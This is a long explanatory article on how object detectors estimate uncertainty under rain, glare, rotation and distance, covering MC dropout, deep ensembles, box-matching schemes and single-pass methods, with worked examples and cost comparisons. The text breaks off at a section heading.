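# Uncertainty estimates in object detection under rain, glare, rotation and distance

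## What a detector outputs and what its uncertainty means

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, drones and warehouse robots use detectors to find objects around them. A detector learns from images on which people have drawn the boxes, and its accuracy drops, sometimes badly, on images that look different from those.

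Some detectors output an extra number for each box that estimates how uncertain the model is. Engineers want this number to rise when rain, glare, a tilted camera or distance makes the image unlike the training images, so that a car can slow down or a drone can ignore the box. The number's uses depend on what it measures, which in turn depends on how the detector produces its boxes.

### From a street image to a handful of boxes

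*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a detector that makes a convenient example. Given a photograph of a street with some parked cars, a van and two people crossing, RetinaNet uses a convolutional network to turn the pixels into five feature maps. Each map is a grid in which every cell holds 256 numbers describing one patch of the image. The grids range from fine to coarse. A cell in the finest grid represents a patch 8 pixels wide, which suits a pedestrian far down the street, while the coarser grids suit the van.

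Every cell has nine reference boxes of fixed sizes and shapes, called anchors. A detector of this type examines roughly 100,000 candidate locations per image. For each anchor, one small subnetwork outputs a separate score for every class, and another outputs four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to better fit a nearby object.

Nearly all the candidates cover road, wall or sky. The detector discards those whose best class score falls below a user-set threshold. A parked car will usually still have several overlapping boxes on it, so the detector then applies non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. Out of 100,000 candidates, perhaps six detections remain.

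Other detectors produce the same kind of list differently. In *Faster R-CNN*, by Ren, He and colleagues (2015), one network first scores nine anchors at each of roughly 2,400 positions on whether they contain an object, and a second stage classifies the objects in the highest-scoring regions. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still use non-maximum suppression, but their own model and the transformer-based DETR family do not.

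Filtering detections by confidence matters more for uncertainty than the detector's architecture does. The confidence threshold removes detections along with their uncertainty estimates, so any average over "the detections" covers only those that remain. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) compared several uncertainty methods in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* and found that the threshold was the setting that most affected the trade-off between detection accuracy and how well uncertainty ranked the errors.

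### Correct, false and missed

To judge a detection, evaluators compare its box with the hand-drawn one by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Suppose a car's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 120 × 50 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000 = 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

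A detection is correct if it matches a labelled object, meaning that the two have the same class and their IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. A false detection matches no labelled object. A missed object is a labelled object with no matching detection. Benchmarks normally match each labelled object to at most one detection, so a second box on the same car also counts as false.

"False" detections therefore include a pedestrian detected in a reflection, a van labelled as a car, and a correct box on a bicycle that the annotators missed. Whether a detection counts as false also depends on the threshold. The shifted car box above is correct at 0.5 and false at 0.75, so any claim that false detections carry higher uncertainty applies to a particular threshold.

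Missed objects pose a different problem, since they have no box to attach a number to. In the tests in *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes the surroundings of objects, some objects lost their boxes altogether, while those that still had one kept nearly the same high scores. The remaining scores therefore gave little sign that anything was wrong. Lowering the score threshold brought back only some of the missing objects.

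### Confidence score, aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty

A detector's confidence score is a network output that training has pushed towards 1 on objects and towards 0 elsewhere, though people often read it as a statement of uncertainty. How it is calculated varies between detectors. For the YOLO family, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as the product of three factors: the probability of the class given that there is an object, the probability that there is an object, and the IoU between the predicted and the true box. In use there is no true box to compare with, so the network can only estimate the IoU. A score of 0.60 can therefore come from a clear car in a loose box (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70) or from a tight box around an object that may not be a car (0.67 × 0.95 × 0.95).

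A detector can give a wrong label a high confidence score when the input is unusual. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, converted a colour photograph of a meal to greyscale and ran a standard detector on it. The detector labelled plates of food as "person", with confidence scores of 77% and 81%. One picture can't show how often this happens. Detectors also aren't necessarily calibrated, meaning that their scores may not match how often they are right.

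Computer vision takes its distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty largely from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. In the paper's street scenes, where a network assigned a class to every pixel, it was high along object outlines and on objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Many different settings of the network's weights would fit the training images about equally well but give different answers on some new images. Suitable training data reduces this uncertainty. In one example, the network failed to mark out a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty was high there while aleatoric uncertainty was not.

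Suppose a detector gives five scores for "car" on a single box, either from five separately trained copies (a deep ensemble) or from one copy run five times with random units switched off (MC dropout). If the scores are 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.51, all five are close to 0.50, which points to aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the image itself. If they are 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.55, the score depends heavily on which copy or run produced it, which is epistemic uncertainty. The averaged confidence score is 0.50 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them, and neither can the score from a single run of one copy.

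Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Valdenegro-Toro lists uncertainty about bounding boxes as aleatoric, because annotators draw them differently, but also lists box localisation as epistemic. Both entries are reasonable because the terms refer to the source of the uncertainty, and uncertainty about a single box can have both sources.

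### Uncertainty about the class and about the box

For each object, a detector outputs a class and a location, and either can be uncertain. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) call these semantic and spatial uncertainty in *Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Object Detection* that each can be aleatoric or epistemic. That makes four quantities, but most users see only one score.

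Suppose a car is parked behind the van, with its rear half hidden. The headlight, bonnet and one wheel make its class clear, but even the annotator has to guess where the rear bumper ends. More training images would narrow the guess by teaching the network how long cars tend to be, but they cannot show where this particular car ends. The uncertainty is therefore mostly aleatoric and affects one edge of the box. A detector whose only measure of uncertainty is a confidence score cannot express this, and Valdenegro-Toro observes that most state-of-the-art detectors output no box uncertainty.

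A network trained on European streets has trouble classifying a motorised tricycle, even in full daylight with nothing in front of it. Feng and colleagues use this vehicle as an example because it is common in Asian cities and exceedingly rare in Western Europe. Its outline is sharp, so a box around it is not hard to place. The uncertainty about its class is epistemic, because training on a few thousand labelled tricycles would mostly remove it.

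If a detector has no class for tricycles, every label it can give one is wrong. It may also output nothing, because detectors treat anything outside their classes as "background", and training reinforces this whenever an unlabelled object appears in a training image. Bhatt and colleagues tested the effect on KITTI, a collection of driving images, by training on four classes and holding out three. A method for flagging the held-out objects as unfamiliar did better once it could no longer assign them to the background. An unfamiliar object can be classified as background with very high confidence, so a low uncertainty estimate can hide it.

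### What "far from the training distribution" can mean

The tricycle is an unfamiliar kind of object, while a car in heavy rain is a familiar one in unfamiliar conditions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call the first case novelty and the second covariate shift. Researchers call both "out-of-distribution", which causes a lot of confusion because the detector cannot be right about an object of an unknown class, but a known object in changed conditions still has a correct answer, which the detector may well find.

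Rain, glare, rotation and distance mostly change the conditions under which an object is seen, not its correct label. A car is still a car when it is wet or lying on its roof. In extreme cases, such as when glare has overexposed half the image or a pedestrian is four pixels tall, it is debatable whether the image still supports the label.

Whether rain, glare, rotation or distance is unfamiliar to a detector depends on its training data. Rain is unfamiliar to a detector trained on dry streets but not to one trained on a British winter. Cars pointing in every direction are unusual in dashboard camera footage but normal in aerial photographs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer in many applications, since it is generally unclear which distribution an input should be checked against. There is also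 no natural threshold at which an input becomes out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1 to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at factors of 2, 3 and 4. At a factor of 2, the images are visibly altered but the classifier still gets four out of five right, so whether to count them as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice.

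Rain on a lens can raise epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together, because it makes an image unlike the training images and also destroys information. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) requires epistemic uncertainty to increase under a shift when aleatoric conditions stay comparable. Turning a camera on its side keeps those conditions nearly comparable, but rain, glare and distance do not, so a rise in total uncertainty under any of those three is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty has risen.

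### Two questions that need separate answers

A detector's uncertainty can rise under rain, glare, rotation and distance without being higher on the detections that are wrong, and vice versa. Two invented detectors, with uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate this.

Detector A outputs ten detections on a dry street, eight correct and two false, all with an uncertainty of 0.2. In rain it outputs ten more, five correct and five false, all with an uncertainty of 0.6. The uncertainty is three times as high in rain, but within either kind of weather it can't distinguish false detections from correct ones. Pooling the two sets makes the detector look better than it is. If we draw one false and one correct detection at random from all twenty, the false one has the higher uncertainty about two times in three, counting ties as half, but only because more of the errors happened in the rain.

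Detector B also outputs eight correct and two false detections on the dry street, with an uncertainty of 0.2 for each correct one and 0.7 for each false one. In rain it finds only four of those eight objects, again at 0.2, and outputs one false detection at 0.7. Uncertainty separates false from correct detections perfectly in both conditions. The average uncertainty stays at 0.3, even though the detector misses four more objects in rain.

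Real measurements show the same gap, at least for classifiers that label a whole image. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught across 54 test scenarios. Even where the outside images showed unknown classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because classifiers also fail on familiar images. It did worse under changed conditions, where it also rejected many correct predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes much of the field for aiming to catch a classifier's wrong predictions but testing whether methods detect a shift in the data, which is only a stand-in for that goal.

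Studies of detectors can have the same gap. Müller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN with MC dropout on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and on a set of bad-weather images with the same classes. Mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, was 0.270 on COCO and 0.168 on the bad-weather images. The average entropy of the class predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, rose from 0.796 to 1.101, though this kind of entropy mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their figures for how well entropy ranks false detections above correct ones come from the ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether the ranking holds in bad weather.

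## How epistemic uncertainty is computed for a detected object

It usually takes more than one prediction per object to separate the epistemic and aleatoric parts of an entropy like the one Müller and colleagues measured in bad weather. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, were the first to use MC dropout to get several predictions from an object detector. Many later methods either follow their procedure or try to avoid its extra computation.

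Epistemic uncertainty for a detected object is computed by running the detector several times on the same image, working out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object, averaging the class probabilities of those boxes, and measuring the uncertainty of the average. The matching step affects the result a good deal. Image classifiers don't need it, because each run gives one answer for the whole image.

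### Several passes over one image

Training settles on one of the many sets of weights W that would fit the training images. A Bayesian treatment keeps all of them and weights each by its probability given the training data D:

p(class | image, D) = ∫ p(class | image, W) p(W | D) dW ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(class | image, Wₜ)

The integral is intractable for a network with millions of weights, so MC dropout and deep ensembles replace it with an average over a few weight sets, W₁ to W_T. The two methods differ in how they obtain these sets.

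MC dropout gets multiple sets of weights from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. In 2015, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, and argued that each pass then draws a set of weights from a rough approximation of p(W | D). Miller and colleagues placed dropout in two late layers of SSD, a detector that, like RetinaNet, scores a dense grid of boxes in one step. In *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, Kraus and Dietmayer (2019) added it to 15 convolutional layers of the detector YOLOv3 and switched off 10% of the units at a time; the detector performed worse at 20%.

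The spread between passes depends on these choices. At a dropout rate of zero, all passes agree, and the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero however unusual the image is. Müller and colleagues found that their detectors tolerated rates of only about 1% after brief fine-tuning with dropout-like layers. MC dropout values can therefore rank the detections of one model, but they are not an absolute measure of epistemic uncertainty and cannot be compared between models.

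A deep ensemble often has five members, which differ because each starts training from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere. An ensemble has no dropout rate to choose, but each member needs its own training run and memory.

To reduce the computation an ensemble needs, researchers let its members share parts. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble of five detectors that shared one frozen encoder, the part that turns pixels into features, and trained only the later layers separately. If the encoder fails to pick up a pedestrian in glare, all five detectors miss the pedestrian, so their agreement is only weak evidence that no one is there.

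### Entropy, mutual information and box variance

Suppose that five passes have each put a box on the same object. Let pₜ be the class probabilities in pass t and p̄ their average over all the passes. The predictive entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c

where the sum runs over the classes c. It is 0 if one class has all the probability. With two classes it peaks at ln 2 = 0.693 when each has half. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Miller and colleagues used this entropy as their measure of uncertainty about the class.

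Kraus and Dietmayer instead used mutual information, which Gal had proposed for classifiers:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

The subtracted term is the average entropy of the individual passes, or how uncertain each pass's prediction is on its own. The remainder measures disagreement between passes.

Two invented sets of passes show the difference. To keep the arithmetic short, the only options are "car" and "not a car".

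| | Passes that agree | Passes that split |
|---|---|---|
| "Car" probability in each pass | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Average probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Average entropy of the single passes | 0.673 | 0.064 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.609 |

A probability of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and a probability of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.098 nats. The average entropy of the split passes is therefore (4 × 0.056 + 0.098) / 5 = 0.064 nats, and the mutual information is 0.673 − 0.064 = 0.609 nats. Both objects have the same average probability and the same entropy of that average, so only the mutual information distinguishes them.

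Uncertainty about the box has its own measure. Each box is four numbers, the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges. The total box variance adds up how much each of them varies over the passes:

V = Σₖ (1/T) Σₜ (bₜₖ − b̄ₖ)²

Here bₜₖ is the position of edge k in pass t, and b̄ₖ is its average over all passes. If five boxes on a car share their left, top and bottom edges but are 100, 108, 92, 104 and 96 pixels wide, the average width is 100 pixels and the squared deviations are 0, 64, 64, 16 and 16. V is then 160 / 5 = 32 square pixels, so the standard deviation is about 5.7 pixels.

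The sum V does not show that all the variation is at the right edge. The covariance matrix does, because it lists how much each edge varies and how each pair of edges varies together. V is the sum of the matrix's diagonal. V also grows with the object's size in the image. If the car were twice as wide and twice as tall, and the passes disagreed by the same percentage, V would be four times as high.

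### Which boxes belong to the same object

For one example image in the 2017 paper, a single pass of SSD produced 9 detections and 42 passes produced 393. Miller and colleagues grouped boxes if every pair had an IoU of at least 0.95, which gave 29 groups. This threshold is so strict that a box 100 pixels wide fails it after shifting sideways by 3 pixels, because its IoU with its earlier position is 97/103 = 0.94. They chose 0.95 by experiment, because a threshold of 0.8 often merged boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes, and groups are easier to join later than to separate. As a result, one object usually yields several groups.

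A strict threshold also reduces the measured box variance. The usual grouping algorithm, the Basic Sequential Algorithmic Scheme (BSAS), takes the boxes in turn and adds each to the group it overlaps most if the IoU reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the box starts a new group. The five car boxes above differ only in width, so the IoU of any two is the smaller width divided by the larger. At a threshold of 0.7, all five join one group and V is 32. At 0.95, the box of width 108 is too different from the box of width 100 and starts a second group, and the box of width 92 starts a third. The box of width 104 then joins 108, and 96 joins 100. This leaves a single box with no variance and two pairs with a V of 4 each, an eighth of the earlier value, even though the passes disagree as much as before.

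Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, paired four grouping algorithms with several similarity measures and compared the results on 20 MC dropout passes of SSD. The choice of algorithm and measure changed mean average precision by up to 5.3 percentage points and uncertainty error by up to 3.3. Uncertainty error is the average of the share of correct detections that an uncertainty threshold rejects and the share of false detections that it accepts, at the best possible threshold. It is 0% when the threshold separates correct from false detections perfectly and 50% when it doesn't separate them at all. The sequential algorithm performed best overall, with an IoU threshold of 0.95 and a requirement that all boxes in a group have the same most probable class.

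The other two kinds of algorithm in the comparison had no overlap threshold, so stray boxes got into groups and many accurately placed boxes got a high variance. The threshold prevented that, but some badly placed boxes still had a low variance. The splitting in the car example is one way this can happen.

Researchers also have to decide whether one group may contain two boxes from the same pass. In the 2018 comparison, forbidding this worked best on images with only familiar classes, because merging overlapping boxes from a single pass made correct detections look uncertain. Yang and colleagues tried the same restriction eight years later and got slightly worse results. When one pass puts two boxes on one object, the restriction forces the extra box into its own group, where it becomes a false detection. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the detector outputs duplicates.

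Requiring all boxes in a group to have the same most probable class can completely hide disagreement between passes. In the split passes, three gave "car" a probability of 0.99. Suppose the other two gave "van" instead. The rule puts the three "car" boxes in one group and the two "van" boxes in another. Every pass in the "car" group gives 0.99, so the mutual information is 0 instead of 0.609, and the output is two confident detections of one vehicle. The requirement still improved most of the combinations that Miller and colleagues tested in 2018, presumably because it kept different objects apart more often than it split one object in two.

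### When only some passes find the object

The two passes that disagree with the rest may also produce no box, because a candidate with a probability of 0.02 for "car" and no high probability for any other class usually falls below the confidence threshold. Those passes then have no box to match, and averaging over the remaining boxes again gives 0.99. This average omits the missing boxes, which were the best evidence of disagreement.

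One remedy is to require a minimum number of boxes per group, but raising the minimum turns doubtful detections into missed objects. The 2018 comparison kept only groups of two or more, so it dropped any object found in only one of its 20 passes, along with that object's uncertainty. In 2017, Miller and colleagues tried minimums of 1, 3, 5 and 10 boxes over 42 passes. A minimum of three boxes slightly reduced detections on objects of unknown classes, but it also lowered the best achievable F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. With a minimum of ten, the method could do worse than plain SSD.

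Yang and colleagues keep the group and lower its score. With G passes and n boxes in the group, the final score is the highest score in the group times n/G, with n/G capped at 1. Three boxes at 0.99 out of five passes get 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594, close to the 0.6 that all five passes would have averaged. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the calibration error was 10.4 with this rule, 13.4 with the highest score unchanged, and 14.1 with the plain average of the boxes found. However, the rule puts the disagreement between passes back into the confidence score, where it can't be distinguished from ambiguity, because five passes that all gave 0.594 would get the same final score.

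Kraus and Dietmayer avoid having to match boxes across passes by comparing the outputs before the detector discards any. In YOLOv3, each output slot belongs to one grid cell and one anchor, and the centre of its box cannot leave the cell. The same slot therefore refers to the same place in every pass, and a score as low as 0.02 is still included in the comparison. SSD does not restrict its boxes in this way, so the same slot could detect different objects in different passes.

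The slot-by-slot method has two problems of its own. Besides class scores, YOLOv3 outputs an objectness score, the probability that a box contains any object. Kraus and Dietmayer found that the mutual information of this score was very low over empty background and highest at the centres of real objects, so correct detections looked uncertain. They suspect this happens because objectness is the only output also trained on background, which makes up most of an image. The scale of the uncertainties also varied with anchor size. A half-hidden pedestrian could get a lower uncertainty from one anchor than a fully visible pedestrian got from another, so a single threshold for all boxes makes little sense without calibration.

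### Merging the neighbours of a box

Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019) argue in *BayesOD* that non-maximum suppression discards most of the information about box uncertainty before anyone measures it. Their method runs RetinaNet ten times with MC dropout, calculates a mean box and a covariance matrix for each anchor, and merges all anchors that overlap on the same object.

The covariance for each anchor has an epistemic part and an aleatoric part:

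Σ_total = Σ_epistemic + (1/T) Σₜ Σ_aleatoric,ₜ

The epistemic part is the spread of the boxes over the passes. The aleatoric part is an extra output of the network. Nobody labels images with the correct variance, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. In the simplest version, for a single edge with true position y, predicted position f and predicted variance σ², training minimises

(y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

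A higher variance reduces the penalty for a misplaced edge but increases the second term. For an edge that is 10 pixels off, the total is lowest at σ² = 100, the squared error. Over many images, the network learns to output roughly the expected squared error for similar-looking edges.

Kraus and Dietmayer trained a detector with similar outputs on pedestrians. The aleatoric variance of a box's width rose with the share of the pedestrian that was hidden, with a correlation of about 0.5 for some anchor sizes. The epistemic uncertainty did not correlate with the hidden share. This is consistent with the case of the car behind the van, because the people who drew the boxes also had to guess the full extent of hidden pedestrians.

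To merge anchors, Harakeh and colleagues add up the inverses of their covariance matrices and invert the sum. For a single box edge, four anchors with a variance of 16 each give a merged variance of 4. This would be correct for four independent measurements, but the anchors share one network and mostly the same pixels, so the merged variance is probably too small in absolute terms. It was still more useful than the top anchor's variance alone. On COCO, the uncertainty error for boxes was 30.2% with merging and 43.2% with only the top anchor, where 50% means no separation.

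### Query groups and skipped layers

Two methods from spring 2026 obtain multiple predictions in other ways. GroupEnsemble is for transformer detectors of the DETR family, which have no anchors. Such a detector has a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, and its decoder combines each query with the image features to produce one candidate detection. The training method Group DETR speeds up learning by training several groups of queries in parallel, then uses only one of them after training. GroupEnsemble keeps all the groups, five in the main tests, and sends them through the decoder together. A mask prevents queries in one group from influencing those in another, so each group outputs a complete list of detections. The sequential scheme then matches detections across the lists, with an IoU threshold of 0.7 and the same-class requirement.

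The final box is a weighted average of the boxes, with weights proportional to e^score. A box with a score of 0.9 gets e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times the weight of one with a score of 0.3. The covariance uses the same weights, so low-scoring outliers inflate it less.

GroupEnsemble measures disagreement between sets of queries. The sets share all other weights, so their disagreement covers only a small part of what the model could have learned differently. MC dropout varies the decoder instead. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on Cityscapes using probabilistic detection quality, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards both accurate detections and appropriate uncertainty estimates. GroupEnsemble scored 18.8, MC dropout 18.9, the deep ensemble 19.3, and GroupEnsemble combined with MC dropout 21.4.

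Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth, the method that Müller and colleagues introduced, skips whole blocks of layers at random. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction F(x) to its input x. The method changes a block's output from x + F(x) to

x + (b/q) F(x)

where b is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. When b is 0, the signal passes through the block unchanged. Dividing by q keeps the average output the same. Each pass runs a different selection of blocks, and the results go through the same steps of matching and averaging as with MC dropout. The Bayesian justification is loose. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that one term of the derivation is ill-posed for a random choice among a finite number of networks, and they follow earlier work in substituting an ordinary penalty on large weights.

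Müller and colleagues report predictive entropy rather than mutual information, and the formula depends on the detector. Faster R-CNN divides a total probability of 1 among the classes, so the standard entropy applies. YOLOv8 and the transformer detector RT-DETR score each class independently, so Müller and colleagues compute the entropy of each class's yes-or-no prediction and average the results. If "car" has a probability of 0.5 and the other 79 COCO classes are close to 0, "car" contributes 1 bit (0.693 nats), but the average is only about 1/80 = 0.0125 bits. Müller and colleagues suspect that these two detectors are overconfident because their entropy barely rises on very unusual images. However, dividing by 80 would shrink the rise even in a detector that was not overconfident.

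### Uncertainty without repeated passes

*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) introduced GMM-Det, which measures how far a detection's logits are from those of typical detections in the training data. Logits are the raw class outputs that the network converts into probabilities. This conversion loses information because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, the logits (4, −4, −4) and (12, 4, 4) both give the first class a probability of 0.999. If most cars in the training data have logits near (4, −4, −4), the second set is highly unusual, but its confidence score is the same.

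GMM-Det adds a term to the training loss that pulls the logits of each class towards a fixed centre, which has a positive value for that class and negative values for all others. After training, it collects the logits of objects that the detector identified correctly and with high confidence. For each class, it fits a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions that describes where the logits of that class usually lie. For a new detection, GMM-Det calculates the log-density of the logits under every class model. If the log-density is low under all of them, the uncertainty is high. GMM-Det is meant to catch errors like the one in one of the paper's example images, where Faster R-CNN labels sheep, a class missing from its training data, as cows and horses with scores of 90% to 98%.

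A method by Tobias Riedlinger and colleagues estimates uncertainty from gradients. During training, the gradient of the loss shows in which direction and by how much each weight should change to fit a label better. There is no label when the detector is in use, so the method treats the final detection as the label and compares the overlapping candidate boxes with it. The gradient is small if the boxes already agree with the detection, and large if the weights would have to change a lot to make them agree.

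In the simplest case, the last layer computes a single score s by applying a logistic function to a weighted sum of features h. The gradient for the label "yes" is then (s − 1)h, and its size is (1 − s) times the length of h. This size depends on both the confidence score and the strength of the features, which the score alone does not show. The full method takes gradient sizes from several parts of the loss and trains a small additional model to convert them into a probability that the detection is correct.

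Evidential methods train the network to output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes instead of a probability. With S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. For the classes "car" and "not a car" again, evidence of 2 and 1 gives S = 5, a "car" probability of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 2/5 = 0.4. Evidence of 59 and 39 also gives a probability of 0.6, but S is 100 and the uncertainty is only 0.02. A single pass can distinguish little evidence from plenty of conflicting evidence, provided the network has learned to output little evidence for unfamiliar objects.

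EvCenterNet (2023) applies this idea to CenterNet, a detector that marks object centres as peaks on a map of the image, and estimates the box's uncertainty in a similar way. Evidential training requires its own loss function, so engineers cannot simply add it to a finished detector as they can some of the other methods.

### What the methods cost

Repeating passes costs time, but how much depends on which part of the network has to run again.

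| Method and detector | Source | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, whole SSD network repeated | Miller and colleagues, 2017 | 0.05 s per pass, so 2.1 s for 42 passes |
| MC dropout, late layers of YOLOv3 repeated | Kraus and Dietmayer | 120 ms without dropout, 257 ms for 10 passes, 912 ms for 50 |
| MC dropout or BayesOD, 10 passes of RetinaNet | Harakeh and colleagues | about 4 times the single-pass methods |
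| GroupEnsemble, 5 groups, decoder only | Yang and colleagues | 18.4 ms, 1.7 times a single model |
| MC dropout, 5 samples in parallel, decoder only | Yang and colleagues | 18.4 ms, 1.7 times a single model |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members in turn, decoder only | Yang and colleagues | 53.4 ms, 5.0 times a single model |

Kraus and Dietmayer apply dropout only in the later layers, so they compute the image features once and reuse them for every pass. Ten passes therefore take only about twice as long as one. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 20 passes.

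GroupEnsemble's decoder takes 1.7 times as long as a single model's, compared with 5.0 times for the ensemble with a shared encoder, but the gap is smaller when the whole detector is timed. If the rest of the detector took another 40 milliseconds (an invented figure), GroupEnsemble would take about 1.15 times as long as a single model and the ensemble about 1.8 times. Five complete detectors run in turn would still take five times as long. MC dropout is exactly as fast as GroupEnsemble when its samples run in parallel, so the speed comes from the parallel decoder rather than the query groups. GroupEnsemble has a clearer advantage in memory, since it adds 0.7% to the number of weights, while the ensemble adds 107% even with a shared encoder.

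Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth needs 5 to 20 passes in the tests by Müller and colleagues, and its running time is proportional to the number of passes, as with MC dropout. GMM-Det needs one pass plus a density calculation for each detection. Miller and colleagues developed it in 2021 because repeated passes can slow a detector from about 30 images per second to 5, which is too slow for many robots. The gradient method also needs only one forward pass, but it then computes gradients for each detection. Restricting these gradients to the last layers reduces the computation.

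Researchers still compare new methods with MC dropout and deep ensembles. Yang and colleagues compared GroupEnsemble with both in March 2026. A month later, Müller and colleagues compared their method with MC dropout and MC DropBlock, a variant that switches off connected patches of a feature map instead of scattered units. Both teams also match boxes with the sequential scheme from the 2018 comparison. Neither team includes BayesOD, GMM-Det, the gradient method or EvCenterNet among its baselines, so the two papers don't show whether a single pass with GMM-Det or EvCenterNet would do as well as the newer methods. Two papers are too few to conclude that researchers have abandoned the four omitted methods.

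## Why uncertainty rises, or fails to rise, far from the training data

MC dropout and deep ensembles measure how much several predictions for the same image differ, without comparing that image with the training images. They therefore flag an unfamiliar image only if unfamiliarity makes the predictions differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that users have to verify this by experiment. There is a good argument that unfamiliarity has this effect, but it can fail in several known ways.

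### The argument for rising disagreement

Training pushes every member of an ensemble towards the same labels on the same images, so the members tend to agree on those images and similar ones. Training doesn't penalise disagreement on kinds of images it doesn't include, so the members' answers can differ more as images become less like the training set.

Straight lines show the effect in its simplest form. Suppose several models each fit a line y = a + bx to noisy points with x between −1 and 1, and their values of a and b vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of their predictions is then

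Var(y) = 0.01 + 0.01x²

The standard deviation is 0.10 in the middle of the data, 0.14 at the edge and 1.0 at x = 10. Valdenegro-Toro shows the same effect with a deep ensemble fitted to a noisy sine curve, where the ensemble's variance grows outside the range of the training points. However, researchers tend to demonstrate the effect on toy data with few dimensions, as Xia and Bouganis (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, whereas a photograph has hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

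### Kendall and Gal's test on unrelated datasets

In computer vision, the expectation that uncertainty rises far from the training data goes back largely to a test that Kendall and Gal ran in 2017. They trained one network to estimate the depth of each pixel on Make3D and another to classify each pixel on CamVid, a dataset of road scenes. They then ran both networks on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, and estimated epistemic uncertainty using MC dropout with 50 passes.

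| Task and training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, a quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Pixel classes, a quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Pixel classes, all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Pixel classes, all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

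The two tasks use different units, so values can be compared only within a task. On the indoor images, epistemic uncertainty was 1.8 times as high as on familiar data for depth, and 8.7 times as high for pixel classes. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. The depth results fit that conclusion, but aleatoric uncertainty for pixel classes more than doubled.

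The depth network trained on a quarter of the data had higher epistemic uncertainty on familiar images (7.73) than the fully trained network had on indoor ones (4.87). This is another reason not to compare MC dropout values between models. The test also covers only one large change, from a road to a living room, and doesn't show how uncertainty changes on the same road in light rain.

### Networks that extrapolate alike

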